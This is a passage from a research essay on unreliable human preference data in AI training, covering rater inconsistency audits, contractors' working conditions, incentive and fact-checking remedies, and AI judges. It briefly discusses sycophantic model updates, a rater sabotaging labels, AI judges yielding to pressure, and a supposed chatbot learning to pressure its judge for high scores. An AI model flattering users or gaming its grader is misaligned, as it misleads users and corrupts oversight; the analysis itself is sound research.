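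It is still uncertain how much the thumbs-up data contributed. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that each change "may have played a part". It gives no results for the same update without the thumbs-up reward, which would show whether that reward was the main cause, one of several, or harmless without the others. It also doesn't say whether the users who approved of flattering answers later changed their minds, so it is unclear how much of that approval was hasty and how much reflected what they wanted.

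## Errors in real preference data and the conditions in which raters work

The training experiments used errors that researchers had planted or could check against an answer key. In real preference data nobody knows which labels are wrong, so auditors look for signs of error, such as one person giving the same answer two very different scores. Journalists and a union have separately described the conditions in which paid raters work, but nobody has yet shown that those conditions cause the errors auditors find.

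### Raters who score the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues audited two public datasets. In PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the chatbots' answers out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be for an AI to help with various requests. The researchers chose these datasets because the same person had often rated similar items, which is rare in the data companies use for training.

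They looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. Software scored how close two prompts were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical, and a pair counted as similar if it scored at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

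Both figures probably overstate the problem. The rater had scored the same AI answer twice in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs. In the other 71, she had scored two different answers, nearly always to the same prompt, and may have been right to score them differently.

The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of requests, each rated by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues thought that three of the seven were equivalent in meaning, and that in the other four one request was clearly more harmful. For example, one request asked how a school records its pupils' grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about them. The 240 include about 106 cases in which a rater did what the researchers thought she should and scored the more harmful request over 15 points higher.

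On the three equivalent pairs, which are a fairer test, 29% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points between the two wordings, and 17% by more than 30.

| What both requests asked for | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to find weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
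| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, many individual scores changed a lot but the averages hardly differed, so the changes must have cancelled out. This looks like random error, which more ratings would average out. For the reactor, raters tended to favour the first wording, which scored 15 points higher on average. One person gave it 100 and the second wording 0. A reward model trained on these scores would learn to give different scores for different wordings.

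Whether that would be a mistake depends on whether the two reactor requests are equivalent. The first asked how to raise a reactor's reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the second asked for a plan to maximise its power output while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Both are dangerous, but a rater could reasonably think the first sounds like sabotage and the second like reckless engineering.

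### What the repeated answers were about

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater gave different scores to the same answer, from the same chatbot, to the same prompt. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. In the best-known example, one rater scored a greeting at 10, 50 and 100. Another rater gave both 89 and 15 to an accurate explanation of whether people can bury a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game.

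The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and four as failures of the rating process. In one of those four, a chatbot had only repeated a user's question about when the world will end, and the rater scored the reply 47 one time and 1 another time. The researchers thought the remaining case reflected a real but unsettled opinion about whether an AI should agree with a political statement.

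These labels are the researchers' interpretations. They called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no sensible reason for a preference, so they put every inconsistent score for a greeting or a thank-you in that group. But raters could have had reasons for these scores. PRISM shows people up to four chatbots' answers side by side at the start of a conversation, so a plain greeting may score well next to a clumsy one and badly next to a friendlier one.

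The content of the 44 cases matters more for value judgements, because only four involved contested values. Eighteen were greetings and other pleasantries, and eight were factual questions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' answers are least reliable on questions of value, but their repeated PRISM ratings are too few to test this. PluriHarms is better evidence because how much harm is acceptable is a question of value, but three pairs of requests are also few.

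### Carelessness and the choice of threshold

Inattention is the simplest explanation for inconsistent scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks. These checks catch people who aren't reading at all but can miss someone who is reading quickly or is bored after an hour of similar items. The rater who gave 47 to a chatbot's echo of the question probably hadn't read the response properly.

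The researchers also tested whether age, sex, income, education, politics, religion and several psychological traits predicted who would be inconsistent. These factors explained almost none of the differences in consistency between raters, which is evidence against blaming a recognisable group of bad raters. Tiredness or haste could still cause inconsistency, since both can affect anyone and these factors don't measure them.

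Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether their results depended on how similar two prompts had to be. In PRISM, the share of inconsistent pairs stayed between 54% and 55% whether they required a similarity of 0.6 or 1. They took this as a sign that the result was robust, but the check doesn't match their earlier analysis. At the same threshold of 0.9, the earlier analysis covered 683 pairs, of which 19.9% were inconsistent, while the check covered 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. The share should also fall as prompts become more alike, if raters are responding to differences between them.

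A likely explanation is that the larger count includes different answers to the same prompt. PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations. If each opens with four answers, they can be paired in six ways, giving about 48,000 pairs with identical prompts. Raters are supposed to score those answers differently. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56% of the similar pairs they rated. That figure is close to the larger count and probably has the same flaw, so it is not safe to use as an error rate.

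### Whether inconsistent raters are more lenient

Ghafouri and colleagues make the stronger claim that inconsistent raters in PluriHarms tend to be more lenient. Raters in the more consistent half scored requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than raters in the other half. If they are right, inconsistent ratings would bias a reward model towards accepting harmful requests, and averaging the ratings would not correct this.

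This test measured how consistently each rater scored requests on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than pairs of near-identical requests. Three AI models sorted the requests into themes. For each rater and theme, the researchers divided the variation in her scores by the variation expected in a random set of her ratings of the same size. They treated a high ratio as inconsistency.

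Requests on the same theme can deserve very different scores. Suppose that, of five requests about privacy, two ask for help with stalking someone and three ask how to protect one's own data. One rater gives all five a score of 90. Another gives the first two 90 and the rest 10, for an average of 42. The second rater would tend to look less consistent and more lenient, because her scores vary more and are lower on average, but she may just have read the requests more carefully.

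In the researchers' statistical model, differences between themes also accounted for about half of the ratio's variation, and differences between raters for only about a ninth. People whose scores vary more within a theme are more lenient on average, but this is weak evidence that raters become more lenient when they judge badly, and there is no answer key for checking whether the stricter raters were right.

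The most quoted result, that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, relies on the same ratio. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at a time and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or about 11%, when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure seems to combine both changes, which together make up 18.7% of the prompts.

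Some flips are expected when one group of raters is 13 points stricter than another, because requests with scores near 50 will cross that threshold. PluriHarms also includes requests chosen because they divide people, so close verdicts are probably more common there than in ordinary data. Still, the result shows that a developer who uses small panels can change what counts as harmful by choosing which raters to keep. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether dropping the inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

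### Rereading the labels

Other auditors have reread raters' comparisons to see whether they make sense. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, did this with a sample of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the collection in which Wu later reversed labels on purpose. They found six reasons why a label might be unreliable:

- The rater made a clear mistake.
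- The question was a matter of taste, and the rater knew too little about the user to judge.
- Raters cared about different things. Some wanted a direct answer, for example, and others preferred a chatbot that asked a follow-up question.
- Raters cared about the same thing but set the bar at different heights.
- Both answers gave harmful advice, such as how to cheat in an exam.
- Both answers were wrong or irrelevant.

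The problem in the last two cases was the rating form, which had no "both are bad" option, so raters had to pick one answer arbitrarily or because of some trivial difference.

Yeh and colleagues examined the comparisons on which annotators agreed least. They attributed 28% of the problems to taste and missing context, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds, which leaves 6% for all other causes, including clear mistakes. When annotators agreed that both answers were bad, the main reasons were harmful advice (39%), misinformation or irrelevance (36%) and different criteria (25%).

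Yeh and colleagues' example of a clear mistake shows how hard it is to identify one. A user who had been discussing ideas for dates wrote that board games were a great idea and asked, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" The rater chose an answer that enthused about board games and offered to help invent a new one. The rejected answer suggested other activities, such as dancing, hiking and cooking together. The choice looks like an error if the user wanted other activities, as Yeh and colleagues assumed, but "others" could also mean other board games. The chosen answer is still poor because it doesn't name any, but the rater may have understood the question differently rather than judged carelessly.

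An auditor who reviews a label can only add another opinion. She may have had more time than the rater, which is a reason to take her opinion seriously, but she doesn't know what the rater was thinking. If they disagree, it is easy to attribute this to different criteria when one of them just made a mistake. Asking the same people again is the way to tell which it was.

### Asking the same people again

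*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports one of the few repeat tests that use comparisons of AI answers. The participants were unusually well placed to judge, because the questions came from their own ChatGPT histories and one answer in each pair drew on personal details they had supplied. Even so, the ten who repeated their comparisons after three days preferred the same answer only 68% of the time.

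They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called one answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. With only 29 comparisons, the second figure could easily be no better than chance. Some of the changes may also have been mild, because the form let people call the answers about the same, which would not count as a repeat.

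The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on strong preferences, which left 291 of the 821 pairs. This test is cleaner, but it doesn't measure how well the model handles close comparisons, and Wu's experiments suggest that reward models learn a good deal from those.

Keswani and colleagues studied choices between kidney patients with a much larger group of participants, and could look for gradual change as well as noise. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how often a person's models from two sessions agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the time between the sessions increased, which suggests that at least some people's views were changing. Converse had found no such drift in people's survey answers about electric power and housing.

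Some people's preferences moved more than others'. Of the 404 people, 147 were above the median both in how consistently they answered repeated questions and in how consistently they weighed the patients' features, while 153 were below it on both. When the researchers trained an AI model on each person's choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the second group. In three of four tests, its predictions for that group also got worse as time passed after training. A developer who collects preferences only once would therefore end up with a model that serves some people well but gets worse for others over time.

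These are probably underestimates of how unstable ordinary online participants' answers are. The study began with 1,410 people, but the results cover only those who passed every attention check and gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Those excluded are unlikely to be more consistent.

### Telling errors from disagreement and changes of mind

Random errors, disagreements about values and changes of mind leave different patterns when researchers ask several people the same question several times. Someone who made a random error will usually give her normal answer next time. Two people with different values will each keep giving their own answer. Someone who has changed her mind will switch and then stay with the new answer. Most preference datasets contain only one answer per person per item, so all three look like disagreement between raters.

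The repeat test suggests how misleading this can be. Two people with exactly the same preferences, each as unreliable as the test's participants, would agree only about 68% of the time, not much more than the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and raters. If those researchers and raters were about as reliable as the test's participants, their unreliability could account for most of the disagreement, leaving little to be explained by differences in values. Yeh and colleagues' explanations suggest the opposite. The two datasets are too different to settle the question, but Anthropic could have settled it by giving the same people a sample of comparisons twice.

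Errors that raters make consistently leave none of these patterns. If every rater in a pool is short of time and prefers the warm answer about the father with dementia, the pool will pass every audit described here. Researchers need to know the conditions in which the raters worked to find such errors.

### Time limits and pay

In September 2025 Varsha Bansal reported in the Guardian on ten people who trained Google's AI as contractors. One of them, who worked for the outsourcing company GlobalLogic, said her time limit for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15 after about six months. In those 15 minutes she had to read, check and rate answers of roughly 500 words each. She said this made her doubt the quality of her work.

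Bansal reported in WIRED the same month that some GlobalLogic raters had a target of five minutes per task. One rater said she often missed it and paid more attention to the timer than to anything else. Tasks differ in length, so the two limits aren't directly comparable. Reading two 500-word answers takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace, so a five-minute target would leave one minute to check the facts and decide.

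Another worker told the Guardian that when two raters disagreed, they had to meet and settle on one rating, and that the more forceful person tended to win. Data collected this way would show high agreement between raters even when their initial judgements had differed.

The broadest evidence on pay comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Alphabet Workers Union, the Communications Workers of America and the nonprofit TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks to appear, and only 30% said they were paid for this waiting time. A quarter relied on public assistance.

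People who lose money whenever there is no work have a reason to accept any task they are offered and finish it quickly, but the survey didn't measure whether they do. Its sample was not random, and unions have an interest in publicising bad conditions. It also covered several kinds of data work, so its figures describe the wider labour market and may not be typical of people who compare AI answers.

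### Ratings outside a rater's competence

Some raters have also had to judge answers they did not understand. Charles Rollet reported in TechCrunch in December 2024 that Google had changed its instructions for GlobalLogic contractors who rated answers from its Gemini models. Under the old instructions, contractors had to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new ones, they were not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the background. They could still skip a task if it lacked important information or contained harmful content that required special consent.

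One worker in the Guardian's report had to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, although she was not an expert. She said she imagined someone newly diagnosed with the disease looking up what she had written.

Google told TechCrunch that raters judge style and format as well as content, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms. It told the Guardian that the ratings are one of many combined data points that help it measure how well its systems work. A rater who knows nothing about chemotherapy can still judge whether an answer is clear. But if she rates only the parts she understands, her overall score will give more weight to clarity and tone and less to medical soundness, the same error the hurried raters made in the earlier worked example.

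If, as claimed, ratings don't directly affect the algorithms, mistakes would distort Google's tests more than its training. But according to a WIRED report excerpted by Slashdot, internal documents suggested that GlobalLogic was using the raters' work to train a Google system that could rate answers automatically. Such a system would pick up the raters' habits much as a reward model does.

The same report says that two workers filed complaints with the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces American labour law, alleging that they had been unfairly fired. One said it was for raising wage transparency, and the other for speaking up for himself and his colleagues. Google replied that the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that those companies were responsible for their working conditions.

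### Raters who use AI or choose at random

The reports in September 2026 that OpenAI's raters were using AI to do their work began with 404 Media, an independent technology news site. On 14 September, Cox (2026) used leaked documents in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* to show that contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models. Their tasks included rating and criticising ChatGPT's responses and checking that they were not too sycophantic.

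Eight days later Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported on further internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects. According to one document, such projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. All three contractors said the rules forbade reviewers to use AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for it. One admitted using AI, telling Cox that they had found no joy in the job and had "just needed a little boost". This contractor shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

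Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train AI models. Mercor replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule.

Reviewers who check other contractors' work look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and tasks finished very quickly. One document tells them not to tell contractors what made them suspicious, and not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They therefore have to rely on their own impressions, and should find it easier to spot written feedback pasted from a chatbot than a preference comparison made by one, because a click on answer A looks the same whether a person or a chatbot chose it.

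A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one, to sabotage the training. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. Wu's experiments with randomly reversed labels suggest that a single saboteur would indeed have little effect.

Raters who consult a chatbot may choose better answers than the saboteur but could do more damage. Random choices tend to cancel out, whereas people who ask the same chatbot will share its biases. A developer who pays for human judgements to correct an AI's biases would then get judgements that reflect them.

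It is hard to say how common any of this is. One contractor told Cox that they saw people using AI "all the time", but a handful of anonymous workers is too few to estimate a rate. 404 Media invites prompt reviewers to contact its reporter, and those with a grievance or a confession may be more likely to respond. The documents, the letter and Mercor's reply make it reasonably certain that some raters use AI and that their employers consider it a problem.

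### The move towards specialists

Some rating work now pays well and goes to people who know the subject. Mercor said in October 2025 that the experts on its platform earned more than $85 an hour on average, over five times the median in the union survey. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had laid off about 500 people who trained its models. xAI told staff that it was cutting back on generalists and planned to expand its team of specialists tenfold.

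Hiring specialists as raters should reduce mistakes about medicine or law, because a specialist will notice a wrong dose that a layperson would miss. It is less likely to make value judgements steadier, since training in ethics did little to protect philosophers from the effects of order and wording. Higher pay doesn't guarantee honest work either. Mercor describes its contractors as experts hired for their judgement, but it still has to remove some for using AI.

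Raters with a professional background also don't always use it. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, freelance journalist Osborne describes labelling AI-generated videos and prompts for clarity, visual errors and inappropriate content. The job gives him financial stability, but he says he doesn't feel he is using journalism skills at all. Khaleda Khan, who graduated in Canada in late 2024, took a job training Grok after four or five months of looking for entry-level media work. A company could truthfully say that people with media training rate its answers, even if those people aren't judging anything they know about.

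### The missing link between conditions and errors

The workers' accounts, which come from several outlets and a survey, are good evidence that some raters in the industry face tight time limits, low pay and assignments outside their competence. In their replies, the companies mostly dispute how the ratings are used or who is responsible for the workers. The accounts do not show how these conditions affect the ratings. A worker who feels that haste has made her judgements worse may be right, but nobody has compared them with judgements she made with more time.

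The audits can't fill this gap, because most of their raters were not working under those conditions. Participants earned $12 an hour in the kidney study and $14 in the repeat test. They worked in short academic research sessions, without GlobalLogic's timers or a supervisor's targets, and still changed many of their answers. A good deal of inconsistency therefore occurs without severe time pressure, and relaxing deadlines would probably not eliminate all of it. Commercial raters may be less consistent than these participants, or practice may make them more consistent.

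Anthropic's data came from people paid to produce training data, but Yeh and colleagues worked from the conversations and labels, without records of how long each rater took. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that other preference datasets open to researchers also usually lack information on raters' time on task, breaks, workload and earlier assignments, and often don't reliably identify who gave which label.

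Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, but do not test, that strain changes what raters reward. A rater who has spent hours on distressing material might start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. If many raters on a project work under the same strain, their preferences could shift together. They would still agree with each other, so the usual check of comparing raters would not reveal the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less about people who compare ordinary answers.

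Companies that time their raters already hold some of the missing records. They could check whether the same person's choices become less consistent, or lean more towards warm or long answers, late in a shift or after the time limit is shortened. Records from a company that shortened the limit for some teams before others would be especially useful, because both groups would be rating similar answers in the same weeks and would differ mainly in their time limit.

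## Which remedies have been tested

The obvious remedy for hurried, badly paid rating is to give raters more time and better pay. Extra time is still untested, but there is some research on pay, mostly about how a company can reward care when it can check only a small part of a rater's work.

### Paying for care

Economists study this as a principal-agent problem. An employer (the principal) wants careful work from a worker (the agent) but can't see how hard she tries, so she may put in less effort where the employer is unlikely to notice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to preference comparisons. In its model, a rater judges a share η of her comparisons carefully and decides the rest by tossing a coin. The company wants to estimate η from a limited number of checks and pay her accordingly.

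One way to check is to have an expert redo some of her comparisons. If a careful rater prefers answer A with probability p, and the expert prefers it with probability q, the rater and the expert agree with probability

1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

On a clear pair, where p and q are both 95%, a careful rater agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, while a rater who picks at random agrees 50% of the time. On a close pair, where both are 60%, the careful rater agrees only 52% of the time, so comparing her answers with the expert's hardly distinguishes her from the random rater.

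Liu and colleagues calculated how many checks this would take on four preference datasets. On three of them, where many pairs of answers were close, a company would need roughly 100 to 500 checks per rater, even if the checker knew exactly how likely careful people were to prefer each answer. A company that could afford this might as well hire the experts to do the rating, although it would have to check their work too.

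They propose checking the rater against herself instead, by giving her some comparisons twice. A rater who chooses at random repeats her choice half the time. A careful rater repeats hers with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ is the chance that she guesses despite her care. If δ is 0.2, she repeats her choice 90% of the time, on close pairs as well as clear ones. This method also doesn't penalise a rater for having different values from the expert.

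Careful people may be less consistent than that. If everyone in the three-day repeat test was careful, their 68% agreement implies a δ of 0.64. A company would then need at least five times as many repeated pairs to measure a rater's care as well as it could with a δ of 0.2.

A bigger weakness is the assumption that careless raters choose at random. Repeated questions don't reveal consistent errors, so paying for consistency would also reward a rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either one.

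Companies can also mix in hidden test questions with known answers, often called golden questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, by several of the same researchers, gives two rules for choosing them. The answers must be certain, because even careful raters disagree on close pairs, so a "wrong" choice there isn't evidence of carelessness. The questions must also look like ordinary ones, because raters who can spot the tests may be careful only on those.

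The researchers find such test questions by selecting the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. This is cheap, but if the model learned from raters who shared a bias, its confidence might be highest where that bias was strongest. The tests would then penalise raters who resisted the bias.

The benefit of adding test questions also depends on how raters are paid. Suppose a rater earns a bonus if her test score is above a pass mark. With more questions, her score reflects her effort more closely, so she can reduce her effort until she is only just safe. Adding questions therefore helps the company less than ordinary statistics would suggest. With n questions, the company's loss from not seeing her effort shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n). If her pay rises steadily with her score instead, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 100 questions to 400 would cut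 the loss to about 44% of its former size with the bonus and 25% with steadily rising pay. The researchers add that steadily rising pay gives the company less control over how much care she chooses to take.

They tested only the rule about disguise. Ninety people on Prolific chose the safer of two answers to each of nine prompts, such as a request for ways to smuggle weapons through customs. Two of the nine were tests. Half the participants were shown these as ordinary comparisons, and the other half saw an added line that told them which answer to pick.

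| | Accuracy on other questions if they passed both tests | Accuracy if they failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised tests | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Labelled tests | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised tests separated good raters from poor ones by 11 points, compared with 7 for the labelled tests. Each group had 45 people, who each answered seven other questions, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone could earn the same bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. Judging which answer is safer depends partly on values, but the researchers had kept only pairs with fairly clear answers.

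### Showing raters evidence

Enke and colleagues offered students a month's income for right answers and found that better pay won't help a rater who doesn't know enough to judge. Jain and colleagues gave raters an AI fact-checker they had built, which searches the web and then judges whether a sentence is accurate. It judged each sentence 50 times. The most common verdict became its rating, and the share of runs that gave this verdict became its confidence.

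Researchers compared an AI's ratings with people's on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI was more accurate overall, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used the raters' votes for those sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest.

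| Source of the ratings | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of raters | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters deciding where it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The fourth figure may be slightly flattering, because the researchers picked the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on these sentences.

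Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 people to find out what raters should see. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. On the 280 hard sentences, only a list of search results and quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, clearly improved accuracy.

When the AI's verdict was right, people working alone were correct 71.3% of the time, those who saw only the evidence 79.3%, and those who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict 86%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdict did worse than people working alone, which cancelled out most of the benefit. Those who saw only the evidence were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people working alone. A rater who sees only the evidence has no verdict to copy, so she still has to make the judgement herself. The quoted evidence may also be useful when the AI has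 drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Another group saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. This neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored it.

The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% probably overstates how much the evidence helped, because the raters who saw it worked later and many had more practice. When the groups worked at the same time, evidence raised individual accuracy on the hard sentences from about 69% to 73%. By the final round, unassisted raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, either through practice or because weaker raters had left. In that round, evidence no longer improved accuracy, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it.

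*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that standard performance pay encourages people to rely too much on AI, and describes a scheme with larger bonuses for the items where human judgement adds most. To pay raters this way, a company would have to know which items those are. For factual questions, it could use a record of past errors to find out, but it has no such record for questions of value.

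The same difficulty limits what developers can take from the fact-checking experiments. In the dementia example, an assistant could correct the rater's factual mistake by showing her evidence that some people in the early stages still drive safely. But suppose 50 runs of an AI all recommend taking the father's car keys. Jain and colleagues could confirm that their fact-checker was right more often when its runs agreed. Testing whether the same is true of value judgements would require first deciding which verdicts are right.

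### Modelling what raters know

Developers can also leave the rating task as it is and change how the software interprets the choices. One approach is to estimate each rater's reliability along with the answers' scores. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two earlier models that do this. Write Δs for one answer's lead over another, and σ for the Bradley–Terry formula. In one model, rater k reports the choice the formula predicts with probability q, and the opposite choice otherwise:

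P = qσ(Δs) + (1 − q)σ(−Δs)

In the other, a trust parameter α multiplies the lead:

P = σ(αΔs)

A rater with an α of 0 chooses at random, and one with a negative α tends to choose the worse answer. The contractor who told 404 Media about picking the worst answer on purpose would get a negative α, and the software could learn from those choices by reversing them.

The predictions stay the same if every score and every α changes sign, so the software has to assume that most raters are trying to pick the better answer. But raters who are trying can still share a bias. In the earlier worked example, once hurried raters far outnumber careful ones, the software fits the hurried majority's scores and treats the careful raters as less reliable. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* offers a method for learning scores and reliability together when crowd workers lack knowledge or click through tasks for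 money. Such methods can identify people who answer at random, but they can't detect a bias shared by the majority.

A single number also can't show that someone knows a lot about cars and nothing about chemotherapy. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model to try to account for what raters know.

Suppose a rater with no medical training compares two answers about chemotherapy and picks a warm one that gives the wrong dose over a curt one that gives the right dose. Standard training treats her choice as evidence that she values warmth more than a correct dose. If the software assumes that she couldn't have spotted the error, her choice shows that she likes warmth but not how much she values accuracy. This could explain why the adjusted model gave accuracy more weight when Singhal and colleagues tested it.

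The developer has to decide what the rater knew, because the rater's choice doesn't reveal it. If she had noticed the wrong dose and not cared, the software would wrongly attribute her choice to not having noticed. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* examines a similar problem, in which evaluators misjudge what an AI has done. It identifies when their feedback stays ambiguous even if the developer models their beliefs, and proposes a looser condition that doesn't require a precise model of those beliefs.

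*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studied the training method. The researchers used small AI models and people working under time limits to imitate unreliable supervision. They concluded that, under such supervision, improving the training labels round by round matters more than optimising for preferences.

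Modelling a rater's knowledge helps less when she has all the facts and gives tone too much weight.

### Asking people to reflect first

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested a system, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that talks to people about their value judgements before they label anything. In the first study, 21 people at a Canadian university judged whether a character gathering apples in a simple computer game was behaving respectfully. Each person commented on a few examples. The system then guessed which features of the behaviour the person was relying on, suggested others, and asked why each did or didn't matter. Later it asked about the case where its uncertainty was highest.

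The same AI model then used the conversation to predict how that person would label new cases. For comparison, the researchers also made predictions from people's comments on examples, without the reflective discussion. In the apple game, accuracy was 68% with the discussion and 59% without it, where guessing scores 50%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and accuracy was 65% with the discussion and 53% without it.

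Simply collecting more labels worked better in the second study. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's labels predicted that person's other choices 79% of the time. Labelling 30 cases took about seven minutes, estimated from the time people took to label all 50, while the conversation took 18. In the apple game, where people disagreed more about what respect meant, a network trained on 30 labels was right only 59% of the time, so the conversation was worth the extra time.

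These are among the few tests of a remedy on value judgements that have no known correct answer, but they measured how well the system predicted people's labels, not whether people would endorse those labels on reflection. All participants labelled the cases after talking to the system, so nobody knows whether they would have labelled them differently without it, or which labels they would have stood by a month later. The system's predictions may also have improved partly because it changed people's views. Several participants said its suggestions had changed what they meant by respect.

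Others have tried similar methods on chatbot answers, but with very few people. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) describes an interface that helps raters examine the considerations behind a preference. Five computer science students tried it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser tool that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation, then prompts them again when it detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation for a trip they had discussed.

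Eight people used the tool for two weeks and reconsidered 71 conversations. Most of those who changed their trust rating for the answers lowered it, often after checking other sources. The change was barely significant (p = 0.045). Participants rated six qualities, so even if none had really changed, there was about a one in four chance that at least one would show a result like this. Still, the direction agrees with the experiment in which shoppers withdrew their favourable ratings of a chatbot after seeing what they had bought.

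People can also reflect together. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced information, have them discuss it and survey them again. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) uses data from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll with 526 registered voters. Afterwards, participants rated people in the opposing party slightly less harshly, by 0.21 points on a 0-to-10 scale.

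A group can also make people less willing to say what they think. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), raters labelled sentences for prejudice against autistic people. Working alone, half of them sometimes used an intermediate label for sentences that were prejudiced against disabled people but not against autistic people in particular. They never used that label when working as a group, and their discussion suggested that they felt less confident about calling a sentence harmless in front of others. The group's labels may have been more considered or just more cautious.

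*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging how AI models influence people's views. It acknowledges that an AI might sometimes influence people better than a poll would, for example by giving them information that moves their opinions in the opposite direction from the poll. So a developer who treats a group's final view as the reference answer still needs a reason to think the discussion went well.

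### Replacing raters with AI judges

An AI judge doesn't get tired or lose money by reading slowly. Wu tested fifteen models from eight companies to see whether such judges are also steadier than people. Each model compared pairs of answers and explained its choices. Wu then falsely told the model that it had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate.

Nine of the fifteen models almost never accepted the false claim, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Wu's human participants did far worse, but they had to rely on memory, whereas the models still had their earlier answers in their context. When Wu had the models first answer with only a letter and no reasons, four of them accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

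Mild social pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated which answer a model had chosen but pressed it to change its mind, the median model among the thirteen with usable results abandoned its answer 91.4% of the time. Models that reliably corrected a false record of their choice still abandoned that choice under pressure.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because in ordinary training nobody argues with the judge after it has chosen. But a chatbot in training might learn to write answers that pressure the judge, since such answers would score well. Newer models have overtaken the ones Wu tested and may resist pressure better.

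Even a perfectly consistent AI judge could be wrong about values, because training on human ratings can teach it a bias that the raters share. The fact-checking experiments are good evidence for letting AI decide many factual questions, but no comparable experiment shows that an AI judge is closer than a hurried rater to what people would endorse on reflection.

### Better judgements or better predictions

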